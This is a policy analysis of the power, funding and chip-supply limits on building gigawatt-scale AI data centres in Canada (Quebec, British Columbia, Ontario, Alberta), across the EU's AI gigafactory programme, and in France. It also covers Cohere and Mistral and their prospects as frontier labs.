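Data centres also have to compete with other industries for power. Companies in many industries, including battery factories and hydrogen plants, made more than 150 requests for 30,000 MW in total around the time the approval rule became law, according to a Radio-Canada report in the docket of Quebec's energy regulator (Régie de l'énergie, *Liste des pièces du projet R-4333-2026*, 2026). Dunsky (2026), a consultancy that Hydro-Québec hired to compare prices, describes hints that the government may release new blocks of power for data centres after years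 of giving them low priority. Unless the government releases far more than the utility now forecasts, Quebec will not have a one-gigawatt AI site before 2035.

Hydro-Québec also wants to raise the price for large data centres to about 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly double what big customers pay now. *Factum of 9380-8566 Québec Inc. and Google Cloud Canada Corporation* (Cain, 2026), a report that Google filed with the regulator, breaks this down into 8.71 cents for each kilowatt-hour and C$32.70 a month for each kilowatt of peak demand. The average comes to 13.4 cents for a site that draws close to its peak demand almost all the time. The one-gigawatt campus in the first section averages 70 percent of its capacity, so it would pay about 15 cents if it still reached the full gigawatt once a month. Its annual bill would be C$926m, or about US$660m at C$1.40 to the US dollar, and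 the increase would account for roughly half of that. A lab could afford it, since it would spend several times as much each year on replacing chips.

Google asked the regulator to reject the rate. Its report argues that new power stations will serve every customer, so data centres should not have to pay the full cost of new supply. But it also says ordinary pricing is fair as long as new supply costs about the same as the existing system. In Quebec, new supply costs much more than the existing system. Hydro-Québec puts new energy at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, before the cost of meeting peak demand. The utility has the better argument here, since someone else would have to cover the difference if data centres paid the ordinary price.

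Hydro-Québec wanted the new electricity rate to start on 1 November, but the regulator has scheduled more hearings for December. The regulator's docket also lists an October ruling by Quebec's Superior Court on the two cabinet orders behind the new rates, and a letter from opponents about the orders' annulment. A company planning a campus in Quebec therefore does not yet know what it would pay for electricity.

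British Columbia also depends on dams, and it has AI and data-centre developers compete for the power. They can bid for up to 400 MW over the first two years, according to The Energy Mag's *British Columbia Opens 400MW Power Competition for AI Data Center Projects* (2026). Adrian Dix, the energy minister, put that at roughly 35 percent of the output of Site C, the province's newest large dam. Bidders name their own price, and the utility, BC Hydro, also considers economic impact, data sovereignty and environmental performance. In its *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework*, the Government of British Columbia promises winners a lower price premium and fewer interruptions.

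The Government of British Columbia (2026) expected to notify the winners in September, and BC Hydro (2026) anticipates another call in early 2028. A company that won all 400 MW would have two-fifths of the power needed for a one-gigawatt site and would have to wait until the next call to bid for more. A one-gigawatt site would take most of Site C's output, so one seems unlikely to open in British Columbia before the 2030s.

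### Ontario

Ontario has much of Canada's AI industry. In August it introduced its own rules on grid access, power costs and local approvals, according to *Four provinces set different rules for data centres* (Friesen, 2026). By mid-2025, requests for power from proposed data centres there already exceeded 6,500 MW, about 30 percent of the province's peak demand.

About half of Ontario's electricity comes from nuclear reactors, several of which will be out of service for refurbishment into the 2030s. Supplying a gigawatt to one customer before they return would probably require a new gas plant. Some city councils are also wary, and Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Canadian AI Data Center* mentions debates about moratoriums in Hamilton, Mississauga and Vancouver. Microsoft has nevertheless promised Ontario a large investment in AI and cloud computing.

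### Alberta's gas

Alberta has few dams but produces about 60 percent of Canada's natural gas. According to the Government of Alberta's *By the numbers*, its grid has 23,393 MW of generating capacity, and demand reached a record 12,785 MW on 11 December 2025. The reliable surplus is smaller than the difference between these figures because much of the capacity is wind and solar, which may produce very little on a still winter evening. The grid operator, AESO, therefore set an interim limit of 1,200 MW on new connections for large users.

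Two projects took all 1,200 MW, with 970 MW going to Meta's site and 230 MW to a data centre at Keephills, according to AESO's *Large Load Projects*. The requests listed on 30 July totalled about 19,565 MW, more than the province has ever used at once, and other data centres were still seeking most of that. Many of these proposals are speculative. *Alberta to free up a huge amount of power* (Potkins, 2026) reports that in September 2025 AESO had 33 proposals totalling 20,700 MW and judged only 15 of them, totalling 4,800 MW, to be viable.

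Meta needed a new power station as well as its share of the grid. Pembina Pipeline and its partners are building the 932 MW Greenlight gas plant in the same industrial area, and Meta will pay for the plant's capacity, fuel and upkeep under a long-term contract. Data Center Frontier reports that Greenlight should start in the second half of 2030. Capital Power will supply 250 MW from its existing plants, beginning in the second half of 2028.

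The campus will thus have enough power for about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators a little over two years after construction began, and will reach its full gigawatt after more than four years. The largest American sites open in under two years. The Government of Alberta expects construction to continue through 2029. Meta could later expand the campus to 1.8 gigawatts, and Greenlight has a permit to double in size.

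Building costs seem about the same as in the United States. Meta's C$13bn budget, which excludes the chips and the power station, is about US$9.3bn, close to the US$10bn in Epoch AI's cost model. Greenlight costs another C$4.6bn, including interest during construction.

The contract price of Greenlight's electricity is not public, but it can be roughly estimated. If the owners need annual payments equal to 10 percent of the plant's cost and run it at 90 percent of capacity, that adds 6.3 Canadian cents to each kilowatt-hour. The plant will burn about 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, which at C$2 a gigajoule adds 1.4 cents. Meta's transmission fees, which AESO estimates at C$197m a year, add 2.6 cents. The total is a little over 10 cents before maintenance and carbon charges. That is only about a quarter below Quebec's proposed rate, so Alberta's main advantage is that a company can get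 a gigawatt there.

Alberta will also charge a levy of up to 2 percent of the value of a data centre's computing equipment, which the owner can deduct from its provincial corporate income tax. A one-gigawatt campus contains $21.7bn of servers and networks, so the levy could reach $434m.

The next company cannot do quite what Meta did, because no grid capacity remains under the 1,200 MW limit. On 9 June the province enacted a regulation that *Alberta's BYOG Framework* (Kennedy, Ignasiak and colleagues, 2026) describes as codifying its policy of "bring your own generation". According to Potkins, AESO proposes that developers that commit to building gas plants could share 1,600 MW of temporary grid access for up to three years, and AESO would cut them off first in a shortage. They would need local zoning approval, and each plant would have to be able to supply its data centre without help from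 the grid. Wind and solar projects do not qualify for now.

AESO had hoped to finish these rules in August, but its *Phase 2A* (2026), updated in September, still listed the process as under consultation. If a second developer committed to a plant in mid-2027 and built it as quickly as Greenlight's owners expect to build theirs, it would have a gigawatt of its own power in late 2031. Temporary access could bring part of the site into use two or three years earlier. That assumes the developer could get turbines, which Greenlight's owners reserved well in advance.

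Local opposition could cause further delays. Rocky View County, near Calgary, rejected plans for a 1,100-acre data-centre campus in September 2025, and the provincial utilities regulator paused an application at Olds, where the developer Synapse wanted 1.4 gigawatts of gas generation. In November the province proposed keeping data centres 600 metres from homes and limiting their use of farmland, with exceptions for some projects already under way (Friesen 2026, *Alberta proposes new limits on where data centres can go*). Those rules would favour more sites like the one Meta chose, in an industrial zone full of refineries. Potkins reported the same month that another giant data centre was planned next to Meta's.

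The Pembina Institute, an environmental group, warned that consumers could pay more if data centres' reliance on gas pushes up its price (Potkins, 2026, *Meta to spend $13B on sprawling Alberta data-centre complex*). A lab with climate targets would also have to explain its choice of Alberta, where the grid emits nearly five times as much carbon per unit of electricity as the national average. Meta says it will match its consumption with clean-energy purchases. Ottawa agreed in November 2025 to suspend its clean-electricity regulations in the province while the two governments negotiate a carbon price.

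### Cold air and scarce water

Meta plans to cool its campus with dry equipment and says the site will use less water in a year than a typical golf course. Dry cooling works well in Alberta because the air is cold for much of the year. If the climate lowers a one-gigawatt campus's average PUE by 0.1, the campus saves about half a terawatt-hour a year, worth C$66m at Quebec's proposed rate. The climate does less to reduce the size of the grid connection, because Edmonton can pass 30°C in July. But electricity demand in both Alberta and Quebec peaks in winter, when a data centre's fans and chillers use the least power.

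Meta's golf-course comparison excludes the power station's water use. An efficient gas plant of Greenlight's size would consume about 5.5 billion litres of water a year with cooling towers. Air-cooled condensers would avoid most of that but make the plant somewhat less efficient.

Water is scarcest in southern Alberta. The province stopped issuing new surface-water licences for the Bow, Oldman and South Saskatchewan river basins in 2006, so a data centre near Calgary or Lethbridge that wanted river water would have to buy an existing licence or get water from a town that has one. Most of the obvious sellers would be farmers and irrigation districts. When a licence changes hands, the province can hold back up to 10 percent of the water for the river. According to Alberta's official figures, which come from Nvidia, conventional cooling towers use 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year, or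 about eight billion litres a year for 833 MW of computers. A developer in the south therefore has good reason to use dry cooling, even though it needs more electricity.

There are also disputes in the north. In The Narwhal's *The AI data center boom is here*, Chief Sheldon Sunshine of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation recalls learning from a press release about Wonder Valley, Kevin O'Leary's C$70bn campus planned next door, in a region suffering from drought. The project has since faced delays and opposition over its environmental impact and the lack of consultation.

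### Federal money and Cohere

Meta is paying for its own campus in Alberta, so the province can host a lab without much federal help. Building a Canadian lab would take far more public or private money than anyone has offered. In December 2024 the federal government committed C$2bn over five years to AI computing, for public supercomputers, support for companies that build data centres, and subsidies for smaller firms that rent capacity. The 2025 budget assigned C$926m to large public systems, most of it from money already set aside. If the two sums don't overlap, they total about C$2.9bn over several years. The government has since invited proposals for sites in Canada of more than 100 MW, and it adopted a national AI strategy in June 2026.

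It has also invested in Cohere, the Canadian company closest to being a frontier lab. Three researchers founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019, including Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cohere (2026) says it provides governments and regulated industries with sovereign AI, meaning AI that a customer or state can control without depending on a foreign provider. Its models rank well below the leading labs' in general ability, but a bank that refuses to send its records to an American cloud may still buy one.

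Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, should help it sell to European governments and companies. The merger also suits the Canadian and German governments, which have formed a technology alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. The Schwarz Group, a German retailer that had backed Aleph Alpha, committed $600m to Cohere and is leading its latest funding round.

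Cohere announced that round on 29 October with a target of C$7bn. *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026) reports that the round would value the company at C$35.7bn. The Canadian government agreed to invest up to C$1.6bn (US$1.14bn). Mark Carney, the prime minister, said Cohere planned to keep its headquarters in Canada, and the company will invest about US$1.2bn in computing there by 2030. Cohere would not disclose how much of the C$7bn it had secured, though its finance chief told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it".

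At Epoch AI's average of $38bn per gigawatt of IT power, these sums would buy the following:

| Money | US$ | IT power | GB200 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's planned computing in Canada | 1.2bn | 32 MW | 15,000 |
| Federal computing commitments to 2025 | 2.1bn | 55 MW | 26,000 |
| Cohere's whole funding round | 5.0bn | 132 MW | 63,000 |
| One-gigawatt campus | 31.7bn | 833 MW | 400,000 |

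If Cohere spent its entire funding round on one data centre, that centre would have roughly a ninth of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest site today. The computing capacity Cohere has promised to build in Canada by 2030 would be about half that of the world's largest site in August 2024. A one-gigawatt campus would cost more than Cohere is worth.

Cohere could rent instead, and at first it would get more computing power for its money because it would not have to pay for the building or the chips. But the leading labs also rent, and US$5bn would cover Anthropic's compute bill for only about a month and a half. Cohere would also have to pay salaries out of its budget. Its founders reject the idea that only the giants can build at the frontier, but with this much money they would need a far cheaper way to train models than their rivals have.

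Customers may eventually supply more of the money. Cohere says its annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165 percent in the year to September, and that it now has 300 customers, including two of Canada's largest banks. That growth is a good reason to expect Cohere to succeed as a software company, but it would have to continue for years to pay for a frontier training programme. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8bn in a single quarter.

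### Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton

Canada is stronger in researchers than in capital. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton did much to create modern AI, and all three spent long careers at Canadian universities. In 2017 the federal government built the world's first national AI strategy around their groups, with C$125m for research and three institutes. Mila, in Montreal, grew out of Bengio's laboratory and is one of the largest academic centres for deep learning. The Vector Institute in Toronto works closely with banks, hospitals and other employers. Amii, in Edmonton, is best known for reinforcement learning, a method in which programs learn by trial and reward. Frontier labs now use it heavily to train their models.

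The strategy also pays for research chairs, which help universities recruit scientists from abroad and keep those they have. A renewal in 2021 provided C$444m (about US$317m) over ten years for the whole programme, as much as Anthropic spends on its staff every 17 days. A chair offers academic freedom and a stable job in a pleasant city, but the federal government cannot match a frontier lab's pay or give a professor 100,000 accelerators for experiments.

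Many of the people Canada trains therefore leave. Ilya Sutskever, who studied under Hinton, co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco. Foreign companies have opened laboratories in Canada to hire people who would rather stay, but the companies can also close these laboratories. DeepMind opened its first office outside Britain in Edmonton in 2017, to work with Sutton and his colleagues, and closed it in 2023.

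The Canadian government now wants to recruit researchers who feel unwelcome in the United States. Its 2025 budget offered C$1.7bn to bring in more than a thousand researchers across all fields and promised faster immigration for holders of the American H-1B work visa. These measures could help a lab that already had the computers it needed. Without the computers, Canada would mostly be adding to the supply of people American labs hire.

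### Dependence on the United States

Almost everything Canada plans to build relies on American technology. The chips in Meta's campus and nearly all of those in Canadian-owned data centres will be American designs. Canadians lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June along with everybody else, and the Commerce Department could require licences for chips as easily as it did for models. Canada has usually been exempt from such requirements, but its exemption depends on good relations with Washington, and the two countries spent much of 2026 arguing about trade.

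Dependence on American chips is a weak objection to Canada housing an American lab. Meta would use American chips wherever it built, and an administration that cut off the Alberta campus would hurt an American company. If Washington did stop deliveries, the installed machines would keep running for some years, but the site would soon fall behind its rivals.

The objection applies more strongly to growing a Canadian lab, because the purpose of such a lab would be to free the country from foreign decisions. Cohere depends on Nvidia for chips, and Nvidia is also a shareholder. Canadian ownership offers some protection. A US court can compel an American cloud company to hand over data it holds in Canada. Bell, which is developing a 300 MW AI campus near Regina, and Telus, which plans several sites in British Columbia, are Canadian companies under Canadian jurisdiction. They could protect a customer's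 records from an American court order, but they could not replace their accelerators if the US government blocked the sale of new ones.

Canada could retaliate, because it sells the United States oil, gas and electricity. Hydro-Québec has supplied part of the New York metropolitan area since June. But most Canadian exports go south, so Canada would lose more than the United States in a prolonged dispute. The threat is useful mainly because both governments would prefer to avoid one.

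Provinces have more bargaining power with the companies because they decide who gets electricity. Alberta expects about C$250m a year from Meta's project in royalties, taxes, levies and fees. Data Center Frontier notes that a campus built for Meta's worldwide services does not necessarily give Canadian organisations any computing capacity. A province could demand a share of a site's computing capacity in return for a grid connection, and British Columbia already considers data sovereignty when it chooses among bids. Alberta could most easily make this demand now, while developers are asking for sixteen times as much power as it has allocated.

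## The European Union's gigafactory programme

The European Union plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train and run very large models, in at least seven member states. They are its main attempt to supply the compute that a European frontier lab would need. The EU has specified the data centres it wants and offered to be one of their first big customers, whereas in Canada companies choose what to build and the provinces decide who gets power.

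The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers with EU and national money, runs the programme. It already oversees 19 smaller "AI factories", which support start-ups and small companies for free. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a briefing for bidders, puts the investment in them at €2.6bn. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But owners of the biggest private AI data centres mostly don't enter them in that ranking. JUPITER has the computing power of about 24,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 has about 60 times as much.

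A gigafactory must have at least three to four times JUPITER's capacity. The terms are in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), which offers contracts for two sizes of site:

| Per site | Medium (up to four) | Large (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, minimum H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Second phase, minimum H100 equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
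| Second phase, minimum IT load | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money, first phase | €100m | €200m |
| EU money, second phase | up to €400m | up to €800m |

### Who builds, buys and uses the computers

A consortium of companies, investors and public bodies builds and pays for each site. The consortium's lead member must be under EU control, and the company that operates the site must be established in a member state and run critical services from inside the EU. Other consortium members can come from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, so American companies can take part. Representatives of the Commission and of the contributing governments must approve any substantial change of ownership.

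Under provisional rules that EuroHPC JU presented in June, a consortium needs average yearly turnover above €200m and must have built at least one AI site of 5 MW or more in the last three years. A large gigafactory needs 30 times as much power as that 5 MW minimum.

The public money is an advance order for computing time. Once a consortium signs its contract, it has up to 18 months to build the first phase at its own expense. After the site passes a technical audit, the EU and the participating governments start paying for computing time in instalments over five years, at a price the consortium offered in its bid. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical essay from a European think tank, explains that EU law also allowed direct contributions to construction costs, but the tender uses only the advance order.

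Guaranteed income should make it easier for a consortium to borrow, though the amounts are modest. For the first phase of a large site, the EU would pay up to €200m and national governments would have to match it, which together comes to at most €80m a year. That is $92m at $1.15 to the euro, less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a day.

The EU's payments also cannot exceed 17 percent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. With matching national funds, public bodies can cover about a third of that spending. If the consortium charged them at cost, this money would buy roughly a quarter of a site's capacity, because the price of computing time also has to cover buildings, power and staff.

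Researchers, public authorities and companies, especially small companies, would use the public share of computing time. At the large sites, 40 percent of this time would initially go to ready-made services, such as access to finished models, and the rest to managed hardware and development tools. At the medium sites, the split would be even.

The consortium sells the remaining capacity to whatever customers it can find. EuroHPC JU says the sites are "open to a global user base" and explicitly allows hyperscalers to become anchor customers, which commit early to renting a large share. The hyperscalers could run their own services on that share without meeting all of the EU's sovereignty conditions, although the operator would still have to screen their users. A gigafactory could therefore run an American lab's models for an American cloud company, which would count as housing.

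### From 2025 announcement to 2026 tender

The Commission announced the plan in February 2025 as part of its InvestAI initiative. According to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*, the plan aimed to raise €20bn for up to five sites. The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, later agreed with the Commission to advise consortia and possibly help finance them.

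By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 member states. *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (European Commission, 2025) reported that the respondents expected to buy at least three million of the newest accelerators. If those were GB200s, Epoch AI's figures imply that they would need about 6.3 gigawatts of IT power and cost roughly $240bn, including their buildings. The expressions of interest were not binding, so the total is better evidence of enthusiasm than of available money.

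The Commission planned to open formal bidding in the last quarter of 2025, but the necessary change to EU law took effect only in January 2026. The tender followed on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids. That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because three weeks remained and companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

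On 5 November EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for the medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could complete their budget procedures and commit their money. It kept the 3 December deadline for the large sites.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), which announced the tender, promised a selection in early 2027 and operation within 18 months. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target. The schedule for the large sites has since slipped by only three weeks, so they could plausibly still open in the second half of 2028 if the consortia build on time. The schedule for the medium sites has slipped by 12 weeks, and they are more likely to open around the end of that year.

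Those dates are for the first phase. Once money from the next EU budget is available, a consortium gets up to 12 more months to expand, so the sites will probably not reach full size before 2029. Consortia must build about as fast as the builders of the largest American sites, but the EU will have spent about two years choosing them. At the rate Epoch AI reports, the computing power of the world's largest site grows roughly tenfold in that time.

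### What the €30 billion consists of

The Commission's headline figure is €30bn, of which the EU and national governments would provide up to €10bn and private investors the rest. Only a small part of the total is certain:

| Source | Amount | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| EU, current budget | €1bn | Committed, if bidders meet the terms |
| Member states, first phase | €1bn | National budgets |
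| EU, next budget | up to €4bn | Agreement on the 2028–2034 budget |
| Member states, second phase | up to €4bn | Later national commitments |
| Private investors | €20bn | What consortia can raise |

The €1bn consists of €100m for each of four medium sites and €200m for each of three large ones. Governments must at least match it, and *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026) lists 18 governments that have signed the joint purchasing agreement. A matching €1bn brings the public commitment for the first phase to €2bn, about 7 percent of the headline figure.

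Even the full €10bn would be paid for services over several years, and only after each phase had opened. Companies and their lenders therefore have to raise nearly all of the €30bn first, though some of the lenders and investors may be public banks.

The 17 percent limit makes the public share even less certain. It applies to spending on computing equipment, which excludes buildings, site preparation and general utilities. Five billion euros is 17 percent of about €29bn, so the EU could pay out its full share only if consortia spent almost the whole €30bn on computing equipment. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networks make up 68 percent of the total. At that proportion, a €30bn programme would contain about €20.5bn of eligible equipment, and the EU's share would be €3.5bn. National matching would double that to €7bn, and private customers would have to cover the other €23bn. The public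 bodies would spend the full €10bn only if the consortia built considerably more than planned.

### One large site in megawatts

EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4bn to €5bn. At Epoch AI's average price, €5bn buys about 150 MW of IT power, the minimum for a large site. That is a little under a fifth of the 833 MW available for computers at the one-gigawatt campus in the first section. EuroHPC JU expects the first phase, with 40,000 H100 equivalents, to need 20 to 50 MW.

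The computing power depends on which chips the operator installs. With GB200s, 150 MW could power about 72,000 chips, equal to 180,000 H100s. The formal minimum of 100,000 is much lower, only a little above the roughly 80,000 that the world's largest site had in August 2024.

The seven minimum loads total 930 MW, slightly more than the computers of a single one-gigawatt campus would draw. The €30bn budget, about $34.5bn, is also close to the roughly $32bn cost of such a campus. The EU is in effect planning to buy one American-sized campus, divide it among seven or more countries and complete it around the end of the decade. At their minimum capacities, the seven sites would together have 600,000 H100 equivalents, about a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

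A consortium may build a larger site but would get no extra EU money. The maximum public contribution of €2bn would cover about 7 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus.

### Dividing the sites among countries

The division suits national politics better than frontier training, which needs accelerators close together. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, a government must declare in advance that it supports a gigafactory on its territory. It then helps pay for that site. EuroHPC JU ranks the bids by quality and price, so a government's money does not guarantee that the bid it supports will win.

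Spreading the gigafactories across several countries is a reasonable way to get national parliaments to contribute. Few would pay half the public cost of a campus in another country, although the rules let governments without a site buy computing time elsewhere. But the national contributions are small compared with the private investment, and to secure them the EU has given up the chance to put everything into one or two sites that a frontier lab would want.

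Some bids would spread the machines further. Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other companies propose a gigafactory with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). EuroHPC JU requires any multi-site project to have at least 75,000 H100 equivalents at one site, which limits how widely the machines can be dispersed.

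### Whether a lab could train there

A full-size gigafactory could train a serious model if one customer used all of it. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and training runs often achieve around 40 percent of that. At this rate, 100,000 H100s would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold above which California law treats a model as a frontier model. With 25,000 chips, the run would take nearly four months.

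The public share is poorly suited to such a run because many small users will want it at once. EuroHPC JU addresses this with a clause for "exceptionally heavy workloads". If the public buyers ask, the consortium must try to provide the necessary machines as a single block, but only on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement, so a lab could not plan a year of research around the clause.

Renting from the consortium as a commercial customer would be more practical, and the rules allow a site to start with only a few customers. The French developer Mistral, for example, could take most of a gigafactory in its first years. However, the operator must have a plan to bring in many more European users over time, which would make it harder for a lab to expand there. A frontier lab also needs far more compute for experiments than for its final training run, so one gigafactory would help but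 fall well short of meeting its needs.

Open Future's main worry is that too few European customers will want this much capacity. It argues that the companies able to fill a gigafactory will probably include the American cloud providers the EU wants to depend on less. It cites the Commission's finding that owners who rent out new data-centre space often choose Amazon, Microsoft and Google as tenants because those contracts pay back the investment faster.

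The Commission accepts some of this risk. It wants large foreign customers to make the sites viable at first and European ones to replace them gradually. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called access to computing on this scale a "strategic necessity" in a statement quoted by Euronext. That may be true, but the sites still need revenue, and the plan depends on European AI companies growing quickly enough to provide it.

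### Chips from American companies

Nearly all the accelerators will be American designs, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* when the tender opened. The Commission has responded by seeking assurances of supply. It signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm that are meant to give the consortia "seamless access" to hardware. But the companies cannot guarantee that the US government will allow the sales, and the June order against Anthropic showed how quickly it can act.

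In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU also said it would buy $40bn of American AI chips, enough to equip about 1.5 gigawatts of IT power if the sum covered complete servers. But Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025) reported that the statement seemed to make deliveries conditional on tighter European technology security. *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, from the US think tank CEPA, notes that the framework neither created a binding way to fund the purchases nor guaranteed supply.

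On 25 June 2026 the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American-backed agreement on secure supply chains for chips and AI (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). At the time, EU citizens still could not access Anthropic's newest models.

In March the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European companies, asked EuroHPC JU for stronger protection in its letter *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). The tender requires EU control of the lead company, and European-controlled software within four years of opening. It encourages but does not require European chips, and only in the second phase. This is realistic, since no European company sells an accelerator that could replace Nvidia's for frontier training. A gigafactory would therefore protect its users' data better than their supply of new machines.

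### The cloud law and the 15 percent target

The gigafactories are too small to change Europe's position by themselves, so the Commission also wants to make private data centres easier to build. By June 2026 it had released its plan for sovereign cloud and AI data-centre capacity, according to the *EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, a chip-industry association. The proposed law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, still needs approval from the European Parliament and national governments. The Commission aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which requires growth of 17 to 25 percent a year.

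On 30 November, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint with a more ambitious target to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. It proposes that Europe have 15 percent of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026). A group that included the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same share in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*).

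The EU had less than 5 percent of world capacity in 2025, so to reach 15 percent its share would have to more than triple while the total grew. If world capacity increased only fourfold by 2030, Europe's would need to increase more than twelvefold. Tripling capacity, the goal of the proposed law, would leave Europe short of 15 percent even if everyone else stopped building.

The blueprint is not binding (The News International, *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race*, 2026), and its main purpose is to get European industry to use AI faster. Snabe gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). The first gigafactories would open around the end of that period or shortly after.

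American companies could supply much of the missing capacity if they built data centres in Europe for their own use. The EU would then host US labs on a large scale and gain the kind of leverage Leicht describes. A European lab would benefit only if it could outbid those labs for the machines.

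## France and Mistral

A European frontier lab would need plenty of electricity and a team that can train large models, and France has the strongest claim in the EU to both. Its nuclear reactors generated about 373 TWh in 2025, and the country exported a record 92 TWh or so more than it imported. The one-gigawatt campus described in the first section uses 6.1 TWh a year, so France's net exports could have supplied about 15 such campuses. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, is the EU's best-funded developer of large language models.

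### Prepared sites and fast connections

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the government offered AI companies land as well as power. EDF, the state-owned company that runs the reactors, had identified four of its sites for data centres, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*. Some are former thermal power stations, so high-voltage lines already run to them. EDF entered exclusive negotiations with the French developer OpCore over a data centre of several hundred megawatts at one of these, Montereau, south-east of Paris. It would cost about €4bn.

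The grid operator, RTE, also has a fast track for very large users that build near its strongest lines, which it aims to connect in three to four years. Elsewhere the wait is much longer. RTE estimated seven to eight years for a 1.2-gigawatt site that Google has considered near Châteauroux, in central France, according to InternetUA's *Google планує побудувати у Франції ще один дата-центр потужністю 1,2 ГВт* (2026), which relays a report by the French outlet Mediapart. Loupia (2026) reports in *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans* that a connection can take nine years in the most crowded parts of the Paris region. That is longer than it takes to get permits and construct the building.

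Some of the queue consists of phantom projects, which hold a place but may never be built. The Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, has tracked how much power data-centre developers have reserved. Its figures, reported in Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), rise from 5 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to nearly 21 in October 2026. Running at 70 percent of that capacity, the data centres would use about 129 TWh a year, 40 percent more than France's net electricity exports. Most of them will probably never be built, but The Shift Project warns that the reservations meanwhile compete with factories that want to switch from fossil fuels to electricity, according to LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026).

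The surplus also varies with the weather. Many French homes use electric heating, so the surplus is smallest on cold winter evenings. In hot summers, EDF has to reduce output at some reactors on the Rhône and the Garonne, because the law limits how much their cooling water may warm the river. EDF puts the average loss from warm or low rivers since 2000 at only about 0.3 percent of annual output, or roughly 1 TWh at the 2025 level, but these reductions can remove several gigawatts for a few days. The largest planned data centres are in the far north, near the coastal plant at Gravelines, which uses seawater for cooling. For those projects, transmission is a more serious limit than river temperature.

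Water could be a problem at some of the data centres themselves. The association Data for Good estimates that a 400 MW site planned at Gauriaguet, near Bordeaux, would need as much electricity as 730,000 households and as much water as 209,000 people (Loupia, 2026, *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance du Sud-Ouest*). At 150 litres a person per day, that is about 11 billion litres a year, roughly twice what the site could evaporate if it ran at full power and used cooling towers for all its heat. The estimate therefore probably includes water that evaporates at power stations.

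### The gigawatt plans

Nobody has yet opened a gigawatt-scale AI campus in France. Fluidstack, a London-founded firm that rents out AI computing, was the first company to promise one. In February 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the French government for a one-gigawatt site, with an initial investment of €10bn. The site was to have close to 500,000 chips and start running in 2026, according to Data Center Dynamics' *GPU cloud provider Fluidstack signs MoU for 1GW AI supercomputer in France*. The €10bn would have covered about a third of the cost of such a campus.

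In early March 2026 Leicht called this the most ambitious European project. Later that month Fluidstack withdrew from the chosen site at Bosquel, in northern France, and from a second project south of Paris linked to Mistral. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company had won several larger contracts and was turning to the United States. Anthropic, one of its American customers, had chosen it in November 2025 for $50bn of data centres in Texas and New York.

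On 30 May a joint venture between SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, and the French company Sesterce announced that it had won the Bosquel site, where SoftBank promises the same one gigawatt (SoftBank Group, 2026). SoftBank committed up to €75bn for five gigawatts in France, starting with €45bn for 3.1 gigawatts at Bosquel, Dunkirk and Bouchain by 2031 (SoftBank Group, 2026). The other €30bn depends on SoftBank completing that first phase, according to ActuIA's *SoftBank in France*.

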